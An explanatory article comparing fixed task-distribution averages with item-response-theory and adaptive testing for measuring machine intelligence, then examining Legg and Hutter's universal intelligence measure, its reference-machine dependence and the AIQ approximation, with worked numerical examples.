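# Adaptive testing versus fixed task distributions for measuring general machine intelligence

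## Two ways to turn many test results into one score

A test of general machine intelligence is meant to measure how capable an artificial system is across many kinds of task, not just at one, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Nobody can observe general capability directly, so testers have to infer it from results on individual questions or tasks, called *items*. A system might answer one question correctly, get another wrong, and write a computer program that only partly works. An *aggregate score* is one number that summarises a system's results on many items.

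Testers combine many results into one score in two ways. Some fix a *task distribution* in advance, meaning a set of tasks with a weight for each, run the system on all or a sample of those tasks, and report the weighted average. The distribution may be a benchmark (a published set of test questions) or, in one theoretical proposal, every computable environment, with simpler ones counting for more. Others assume that an underlying *ability* in the system produced the results, and estimate it from the results and the difficulty of each item. *Adaptive tests* use this second method and also choose each next item based on the answers so far, much as an oral examiner asks harder questions when the easy ones are going well.

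### Averaging over a task distribution

Write s(x) for a system's score on task x, between 0 and 1, and w(x) for the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score is then

score = Σ w(x) · s(x)

which is the result to expect from the system on a task drawn at random according to the weights. If there are too many tasks to run, the tester can draw n of them with those probabilities and take the plain mean. The standard error of that mean, the usual measure of how far chance may have pushed it, is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. A system that solves 12 of 20 randomly drawn tasks scores 60% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If it solves 600 of 1,000, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

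That calculation assumes that the tasks are a sample from some larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this assumption explicit for language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, and recommends that developers print the standard error under every mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent: *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

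The size of the error bars depends on whether the score is meant to describe only the questions in the test or a wider population of questions. If only the test questions matter, choosing them adds no sampling error, and the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide. Error bars for the wider population must include that sampling error in full. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither error bar covers the choice of population. People write and select benchmark questions for their own reasons, and no standard error measures how the results would have changed if they had written a different kind of question.

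That choice can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents, A and B, each attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. A solves all ten easy tasks and two hard ones, while B solves seven easy tasks and five hard ones. With equal weights, they tie at 60%. If the easy tasks get 90% of the weight, A leads by 92% to 68%. If the hard tasks get 90%, B leads by 52% to 28%. All three comparisons are correct, each for a different mix of easy and hard work.

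Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, turn this observation into a theorem. They place every item on a difficulty axis from 0 to 1, so that a benchmark becomes a distribution of weight along the axis and its average score an integral over that distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a benchmark is from the mix of difficulties a user cares about. This is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the gap between two systems changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark can misstate the gap on the user's mix by at most L times that distance. Agents A and B reach this limit if the easy tasks are at 0, the hard ones are at 1, and the gap between the agents changes linearly from 30 points in A's favour to 30 points in B's. L is then 0.6. Going from equal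 weights to 90% hard moves 40% of the weight across the whole axis, a distance of 0.4, so the limit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 24 points. The gap changes by exactly that much, from a tie to B's lead of 52% to 28%.

When nobody has stated a purpose for the test, Sun and colleagues propose spreading tasks evenly over difficulty. They prove that this is the only choice that protects a given average gap in the worst case, when the tester has no idea where on the difficulty axis the gap lies. Of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, 10 were at least a tenth of the difficulty range away from an even spread. An even spread is not fully neutral, because it depends on how the axis is scaled, and stretching the hard end would make the same spread uneven. The result still shows that an unweighted average carries a weighting that the benchmark's makers often did not choose.

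### Item response models

The alternative is to treat the results as evidence about the system and to ask what ability would best explain them. *Item response theory* (IRT) is the family of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers developed for this purpose. An IRT model gives the chance of success on an item from the test-taker's ability, written θ, and the properties of the item. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, gives each item one property, its difficulty b:

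P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty sit on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above.

In the Rasch model the chance of success climbs equally steeply for every item. The two-parameter model drops that restriction and gives each item a *discrimination* a as well, which sets how sharply the chance rises near the item's difficulty:

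P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On multiple-choice items even a hopeless test-taker sometimes picks the right answer, so the three-parameter model adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four answer options, c might be 0.25. The chance of success at θ = b is then 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%, rather than 50%.

In their usual form, all three models assume that one ability accounts for the results. They also assume *local independence*, which means that once the ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review for statisticians, warn that IRT models typically fail to fit real test data once the sample is reasonably large, so the practical question is how badly they fail and where. Simpler statistics avoid some of this risk. *AI Evaluation Should Require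 Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) contrasts IRT with classical item statistics, which are calculated directly from observed scores and need few assumptions, whereas a one-ability IRT model needs a careful check that a single ability drives the answers.

Using these formulas requires values for a, b and c. Estimating them is called *calibration*, and it usually takes the answers of many earlier test-takers. Counting how many of them failed each item isn't enough, because the count also depends on their ability. An item that half of a weak group fails is easier than one that half of a strong group fails. Calibration therefore estimates the items' values and the test-takers' abilities together. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues did this with 12 language models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and gave each model up to 32 attempts at every item.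 The data determine only relative distances on the resulting scale, so testers choose its zero and unit, commonly so that the calibration group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Now back to A and B. Under the Rasch model, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is a product with one factor for each item, and the algebra simplifies to

exp(θ · S) × (a term without θ) / (a term that is the same for everyone who took these items)

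where S is the number of items solved. The answers affect the estimate of θ through S and nothing else. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on applying test theory to AI, give the full proof and draw the consequence: where the Rasch model holds, the total contains all the information about ability, and which items a system solved adds nothing. A and B both solved 12, so they tie, and it makes no difference how hard the hard tasks were. This strikes many people as wrong at first. B surely deserves something extra for those five hard tasks? But B also failed three easy ones, and in the Rasch model a failure on an easy item is evidence against high ability that exactly offsets the evidence from a success on a hard one.

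The two-parameter model replaces the number solved with a weighted total, in which each solved item's weight is its discrimination. If the hard items have discrimination 2 and the easy ones 1, A's total is 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 and B's is 7 + 5 × 2 = 17, so B scores higher.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60% | 60% | tie |
| Average, 90% of weight on easy tasks | 92% | 68% | A |
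| Average, 90% of weight on hard tasks | 28% | 52% | B |
| Rasch model, number solved | 12 | 12 | tie |
| Two-parameter model, weighted total | 14 | 17 | B |

B's advantage comes from the hard items' higher discrimination, not their difficulty. If the easy items had a discrimination of 2 and the hard ones 1, A would lead by 22 to 19. The tester sets the weights in an average to match a purpose, whereas the weights in the two-parameter model are estimated from calibration data. They reflect how well each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, which may have little to do with how much anyone cares about the task.

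The lead is also less secure than it looks from the totals. If the easy items have difficulty −1 and the hard ones +1, the two-parameter model estimates ability at 0.55 for A and 0.84 for B, each with a standard error of about 0.3, so twenty items are not enough to tell which agent is more able.

Unlike an average, an ability estimate from a one-ability model of this kind rules out A being better at easy tasks and B at hard ones, even though the raw results might suggest it. The chance of success rises with ability on every item, so, as Chen and colleagues note, a higher estimated ability implies better predicted performance on all of them. The model therefore has to attribute the split to chance, which is quite plausible here. Under the Rasch model with the difficulties just given, a test-taker who solves 12 of the 20 tasks will solve 10 easy and 2 hard ones about 10% of the time, and 7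 easy and 5 hard ones about 16% of the time. With a hundred tasks of each kind and the same success rates, chance could no longer explain either split, and the tester would have to conclude that the tasks draw on more than one ability.

Truong and Koyejo describe a dispute among specialists over what to do when items differ in discrimination. Followers of Rasch hold that measurement must meet the requirements of their model. Under that model, the ratio of two agents' odds of success on the same item depends only on the difference in their abilities, so the comparison does not depend on the choice of test. The two-parameter model lacks this property. A Rasch purist would therefore discard items that don't fit the Rasch model, and in the example of A and B would not mix items with discriminations of 1 and 2 in one test. The other camp replies that real items do vary in discrimination, that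 a model should describe the data, and that discarding items that don't fit loses information.

### An adaptive test, step by step

If results are evidence about ability, some items must provide more of it than others. A strong system will almost certainly solve a very easy item, so the tester learns next to nothing from watching it do so. *Fisher information* makes this exact. It measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about ability, and for the Rasch and two-parameter models it is

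I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. With discrimination 1, an item whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability has information 0.25. An item three units too easy or too hard has about 0.045, so it takes more than five such items to provide as much information as one matched item. Information adds up across items, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total. As *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) explains, the error therefore shrinks with either more questions or more informative ones.

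An adaptive test uses this by choosing questions for which P is near one half. It needs an *item bank*, a stock of calibrated items, and runs in a loop.

*Starting estimate.* Nothing is known about the test-taker before the first answer, so the test starts from the population average, usually zero. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), which studied adaptive testing with a well-known physics questionnaire, starts this way and opens with the most informative item at that estimate. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested language models on medical questions, instead drew the first item at random.

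To choose the next item, the algorithm computes the information of every unused item at the current ability estimate and picks the one with the most. In the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.

*Update.* After each answer, the algorithm estimates the test-taker's ability again from all the answers so far. Most implementations combine the answers with a prior, a bell curve of plausible abilities centred on zero. Without a prior or something similar, a test-taker who has got everything right so far would receive an infinite estimate. Some implementations use the peak of the resulting distribution as the estimate, and others, including the medical study, use its mean.

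*Stopping rule.* The loop ends after a set number of items, or once the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold.

In this example, an adaptive test uses a Rasch bank with items at every difficulty and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system solves the first item, which has difficulty 0, and the estimate (here the peak of the distribution) rises to 0.40. It solves the second item, at difficulty 0.40, and the estimate rises to 0.74. It fails the third, at difficulty 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45, so the algorithm will look for a fourth item at that difficulty. The standard error starts at 1 and falls to 0.90, 0.83 and 0.76 after the first, second and third items.

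The decline is slow, and precision turns out to be expensive even when every item is ideal. Truong and Koyejo suggest a standard error of 0.3 as one possible stopping point. Reaching it takes about 41 perfectly matched items of discrimination 1, against some 224 items that are each three units off. Their other suggestion is a reliability of 0.95, which means that the answers have removed 95% of the variance in the prior, and that takes 76 matched items. (The demonstration code in the book stops every test at 30 items. Thirty ideal items give a reliability of at most 0.88, so its 0.95 rule can never come into play.)

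Choosing the most informative item at each step is a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues note that finding the optimal sequence is computationally intractable. They also note that the rule does worst at the start of a test, when the estimate may be far from the real ability and an item that looks ideal may be nearly useless. Highly discriminating items make the problem worse. An item with discrimination 2 carries information 1.0 when it matches the ability, four times as much as an ordinary item, but three units away it carries only 0.01, less than a quarter as much as the ordinary item does there. One remedy the review describes is to hold the discriminating items back until the estimate has settled. Another is to average each item's information over all the abilities that remain plausible, an approach that *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) traces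 to work by Owen in 1975.

Both works also raise the problem that the same few items come up repeatedly while others never appear. In school testing, this lets pupils pass the questions on to others. With AI systems, the overused items could end up in training data. Choosing items partly at random spreads their use more evenly but makes the test somewhat less efficient.

An adaptive test is also limited by its bank, because it can only select items the bank contains. Sun and colleagues estimate that AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that developers often use to follow a model's progress, has a gap covering 18% of its difficulty range, and that its five largest gaps together cover half the range. A system whose ability falls in such a gap will get items that are too easy and items that are too hard. The team filled much of this space by having a language model rewrite existing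 problems to target difficulties. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by about a third on average.

### Where the methods came from

Chen and colleagues trace the idea of a hidden factor behind test answers to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence, and early versions of the item curves to the 1930s and 1940s. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. Allan Birnbaum published his two- and three-parameter models in 1968, in a book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick that set out the general framework.

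Lord, an American psychometrician, is the central figure in the history of adaptive testing, but accounts differ on when it began. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010), a paper on building such systems, traces it to 1952, when Lord observed that a person's raw score, unlike their ability, depends on the test. Chen and colleagues credit the concept to a 1971 paper in which Lord borrowed a statistical procedure for finding an unknown value through repeated noisy trials. David Weiss and others were building working tests by the mid-1970s. According to *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009), Lord argued in 1980 for choosing items by maximum Fisher information, the rule in the loop above. Adaptive versions of large examinations followed, including the admission test for US business schools and the licensing examination for US nurses. Sun and colleagues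 date the first use of IRT to evaluate language-processing systems to 2016, and adaptive tests of large language models are more recent.

### Selecting items and scoring them are separate choices

The tester decides whether to fix the items beforehand or adapt them to the system, and whether to score the results as an average or as an estimated ability. These choices are separate, and all four combinations exist, although people often contrast "benchmarks" with "adaptive tests" as though there were only one choice.

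An ordinary benchmark uses fixed items and averages the results. A standard adaptive test selects items and estimates ability, so a comparison between the two varies both item selection and scoring. The medical study isolated the effect of selection by comparing its adaptive procedure with a baseline that drew items at random and estimated ability in the same way.

Educational tests often use fixed items and score pupils by estimated ability. The international school surveys PISA and TIMSS give pupils different subsets of the questions, without adapting the subsets to the pupils, and use IRT to put all pupils on one scale. Ability scoring is especially useful when some results are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examines systems that were each tested on a different part of an item set, with some getting mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones. In its simulations,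 the ranking by plain average got steadily worse as the product of the share of missing results and the spread in item difficulty rose, while IRT scoring recovered the true order. The paper does not claim that real evaluations follow a two-parameter model, so its simulations show that IRT can correct the ranking when its assumptions are roughly right, but not how often they are.

Adaptive item selection pairs awkwardly with an average score. The algorithm moves each test-taker towards items it has an even chance of solving, so if the item bank fits the Rasch model and has no gaps in difficulty, a weak system and a strong one will both get about half their answers right. The percentage then carries almost no information about either system. Averaging over adapted items makes sense only if the score accounts for difficulty in some other way. The anytime intelligence test, an adaptive proposal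 that grew out of the theory of averaging over all computable environments, is an attempt at such a score.

A tester can also select items adaptively, estimate an ability, and then convert it back into an average. In the conversion Chen and colleagues give, the tester adds up the chance of success the statistical model predicts for each item at the estimated ability. The sum is the expected number of items solved, which rises steadily with ability. It can include any calibrated items with any weights, even items the system never saw. How much to trust it depends on how well the model fits. With the difficulties used earlier, the Rasch estimate is 0.51 for both A and B, which converts to 78% on the mix that is nine-tenths easy. Weighting their actual results directly gives 92% for A and 68% for B.

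## Universal intelligence: an average over all computable environments

A benchmark's average score depends on which tasks its makers include. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a score that avoids this choice by averaging performance over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. Legg and Hutter condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

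### The definition, term by term

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person pressing keys. An *environment* is whatever responds to those actions. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the heads will eventually change its guess.

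Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on how either works internally. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to find out what brings reward, as a dog does when its trainer hands out treats.

Success in one environment is the total reward the agent can expect:

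V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

This sum needs some limit because rewards that never stop could add up to infinity. Agents can also rank differently on early and late rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 each and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to include a number that someone has to choose. They instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V then lies between 0 and 1, and the balance between early and late rewards depends on the environment.

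Legg and Hutter also include only *computable* environments, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities of what happens next. A game of chance qualifies because its probabilities are computable, even though its outcomes are unpredictable. Without this condition, most environments would have no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn, and no computer could run them as tests. The real universe may not be computable, but Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that a computable approximation would be very accurate anyway.

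The weight of an environment depends on its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Program length varies with the programming language, so the definition needs a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*, on which to measure it. The full formula is

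Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments just described. Legg and Hutter call Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) the *universal intelligence* of the agent. The formula has the same form as a benchmark average, with V as the score and 2^(−K) as the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, and this way of weighting is the *universal distribution*. The weights add up to at most 1 rather than exactly 1, which affects the scale but not the order of the agents.

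### Why include everything, and why favour simple environments?

Averaging over all computable environments gives narrowly skilled agents low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score close to zero, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions have been rewarded would score higher, since it would pick up simple patterns in many environments. No agent can have a higher Υ than *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by the universal distribution, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, but no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain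 is specialised for human senses, so they think some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

A single environment, however well designed, could not replace the average. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for any deterministic agent and environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's sequence of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

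Equal weights would not work either, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. The "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready also shows that every search method does equally well when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are not uniform. But if methods differ only under unequal weights, the measure's validity depends heavily on whether these weights are the right ones.

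Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to prefer the simpler rule. A measure that gives simple environments more weight rewards this habit on average, even though the habit sometimes fails. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes one at a time, and the player soon learns that answering "yes" gets the note. On the thirteenth note, "yes" gets the player shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, even though a less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said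 "no" and survived.

Universal intelligence gives the least weight to complex environments, but Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. An environment with an enormously complicated structure is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A simple environment can also be hard. For example, a short program can multiply two large prime numbers and reward the agent for recovering them, which may take a huge amount of computation. Difficulty is central to item response models but does not appear in Legg and Hutter's formula.

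### An example with ten environments

Suppose there are only ten environments, with complexities of 1 to 10 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds in an environment and 0 if it fails. Agent C succeeds only in the three simplest environments, so its score is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or about 0.88. Agent D succeeds in all but the simplest environment and scores about 0.50. A plain average would give C 30% and D 90%. Agent E, a specialist like Deep Blue, succeeds only in the most complex environment and scores about 0.001.

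Whether C should score higher than D depends on why D failed. If D cannot detect even the simplest pattern, its nine successes look like special tricks, and its lower score is justified. But D may instead have an isolated weakness. The score is the same in both cases because it combines results with fixed weights, regardless of what explains them. An item response model would attribute D's single failure on an easy item partly to chance.

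The example exaggerates how concentrated the weight is. It has only one environment at each level of complexity, so half the weight falls on a single environment. The full sum can have many environments at each level, since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and their growing number partly offsets their shrinking weights. But the weights have a finite total, so some finite set of environments must hold at least 99% of it, and the infinitely many others share the rest.

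An agent could therefore get a very high score from a table of stored answers. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up what AIXI would do in the first k steps, for a large enough k. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result, writing that if an agent does well across a vast range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

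A more practical complaint is that the average includes countless environments that nobody will ever encounter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, even though Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. An agent with built-in knowledge of Earth can beat AIXI on Earth and still have a lower Υ. The measure favours agents that can start from nothing, which is a defensible meaning of "general" but not the one a buyer of driving software needs. François Chollet's critique, which underlies the ARC benchmark, also concerns what a system knew beforehand.

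### Complexity cannot be computed

No program can calculate K for every environment. Finding a short program puts an upper limit on K, but in general the tester cannot prove that no shorter one exists, because some shorter programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones will.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of checks. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the ideal and look for better approximations to it. One they suggest is Leonid Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.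 Very slow programs then count as complex, and the measure becomes computable.

This seems a fair answer, since many useful quantities in science can only be estimated. But it assumes there is one definite quantity to approximate, and that assumption is the weakest point of the proposal.

### The score depends on the reference machine

If a c-bit program can make a second universal machine simulate the first, then anything with an n-bit program on the first machine has a program of at most n + c bits on the second. The extra bits hardly affect the complexity of a long string, so mathematicians usually treat Kolmogorov complexity as almost independent of the machine. But c extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, which is 1,024 when c is 10.

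In the ten-environment example, changing the complexities of two environments by 3 bits is enough to change the winner. A second machine that swaps the complexities of the first and fourth environments gives the first a weight of 1/16 and the fourth a weight of 1/2. D now has more than twice C's score, though the agents are unchanged.

| Agent | Plain average | Υ, first machine | Υ, second machine |
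|---|---|---|---|
| C: solves only the first three | 30% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| D: fails only the first | 90% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| E: solves only the tenth | 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machines were simple. Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how large the effect can be. Their setting differs slightly from the original in using a somewhat larger class of environments and discounted rewards, but scores still lie between 0 and 1.

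The proofs rely on the fact that a universal distribution must give every computable environment some weight but can give one of them nearly all the weight. For example, an environment could give the agent a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") or 0 forever ("hell"), depending only on its first action. A distribution that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all the others is still universal, but every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

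Leike and Hutter derive three results from constructions like this. First, for any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores nearly 0 while other agents score nearly 1, because AIXI's preferred first action leads to permanent zero reward in the most heavily weighted environment. Second, an AIXI designed for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Third, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can.

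The last two results use what the paper calls a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter build an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, and sends the agent to hell at the first deviation. They give this environment so much weight that AIXI deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. While it follows the policy, AIXI can't learn whether the threat is real, because the only way to find out is to deviate. A bad choice of reference machine is therefore worse for an agent, which learns only about the actions it takes, than for a sequence predictor, which sees the right answer after every guess and so makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

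Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They proved that some reference machines give silly rankings, but not that an ordinary one would, and they call the machines in their own proofs unnatural. A definition of "natural" would remove most of the objection. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how short a program each needs to simulate the others, and found that none exists.

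Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate with a short program. This limits how much bias a tester can hide in the machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard, and the limit would have to be tight. If the dogmatic prior is to make AIXI obey the favoured policy whenever AIXI expects a reward above 0.001, the machine with that prior needs at most about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends largely on the length of a program for the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is "do nothing".

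Alexander tries to compare agents without numerical weights. He treats the environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem says that no voting rule can meet a few basic fairness requirements unless one voter decides every outcome. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet these requirements without such a voter, and each corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments count as winning majorities. But nobody can write down an explicit ultrafilter of the kind needed, so nobody can carry out the vote. Different ultrafilters can also favour different agents, so the choice of ultrafilter matters much as the choice of machine does.

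So choosing a reference machine for the universal average still means choosing a task distribution, though the choice is harder to see. How much this matters for the reference machines people would actually pick is an empirical question, and answering it requires a test that can be run.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built one and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid calculating complexity by generating programs at random. If a fair coin decides each bit of a program, the chance of getting one particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), which is the weight that the universal distribution calls for. A tester can therefore generate N random programs, run the agent in the environment each one defines, and take a plain mean:

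AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) · Σ (reward of π in program pᵢ)

The sampling already applies the weighting, so the tester does not have to compute each environment's complexity. This saves a great deal of work. The C-test, an earlier test in which people continue sequences of letters, does use complexity values, and finding the value for a single 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. Sampling changes the measure slightly, because an environment gets weight from every program that produces it, not only the shortest. The tester also never learns how complex any particular environment is.

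Legg and Veness worried about the choice of reference machine. On a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, environments built from lists would have short programs and so dominate the test, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. The ideal might be a machine so much like the real world that a problem was as likely to come up in the test as in life, but it would be very hard to build. For simplicity, they instead chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Its instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number at the pointer, read input, write output, and start and end loops. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol.

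In each cycle, the program runs with the agent's latest and earlier actions on its input tape. The first symbol it writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. For example, a program that reads the latest action and writes it unchanged gives the highest reward to an agent that always picks the highest symbol. Legg and Veness discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write, as well as any that exceed 1,000 steps in a cycle; about 90% stay within that limit. They also replace the cap on total reward with episodes of fixed length.

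One extra bit in each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected score of zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) suggested this baseline in *Measuring universal intelligence*, which redesigned the measure as an adaptive test.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- *Random* picks its actions by chance.
- *Freq* keeps the average reward of each action and usually picks the best one, ignoring its observations.
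- *Q(0)* and *Q(λ)* are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation.
- *HLQ(λ)* is a similar method that adjusts its own learning rate.
- *MC-AIXI* is a computable approximation of AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts.

Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which takes much more computing time. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order listed, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top, as their designs would suggest. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. Its elaborate model seems to learn slowly and help only after many cycles. More simulations per move consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but letting its model look further back stopped helping at a depth of about eight.

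To see how much the reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, lengthened the observations, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computing time. They report qualitatively similar results each time. But these are all variations on one small machine, BF, which Legg and Veness acknowledge is a single data point. They are encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave sensible results.

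The sampled programs also suggest that, at least on this machine, the average tests more than trivial patterns. Of 200,000 usable BF programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness looked through a selection and found programs of fewer than five symbols not very interesting, while many of about 30 symbols were incomprehensible to them.

### Adaptive sampling for a fixed average

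AIQ's sampling is adaptive. Legg and Veness divide the programs into groups, or *strata*, by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain, and they know each stratum's share of the total weight. As the test runs, it estimates how much the agent's rewards vary within each stratum. It then directs more of the remaining runs to strata with large weights and widely varying rewards, because the ideal number of runs in a stratum is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its rewards.

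Suppose short programs hold 40% of the weight and long ones 60%, and an agent's rewards have a standard deviation of 15 on short programs and 40 on long ones. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 6 and 24, so short programs should get 20% of the runs. If the agent averages 80 on short programs and 40 on long ones, the plain mean of all its results will be about 48, which is too low because long programs make up 80% of the runs but only 60% of the weight. Weighting each stratum's average by its original weight gives the correct estimate, 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.95. Ordinary random sampling would need nearly 1,600 runs to match it.

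In Legg and Veness's test of HLQ(λ), adaptive sampling reduced the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and shifted sampling toward programs of 20 to 40 symbols. They estimate that this made the test about four times as efficient. To compare two agents, they save more runs by testing both on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample by luck.

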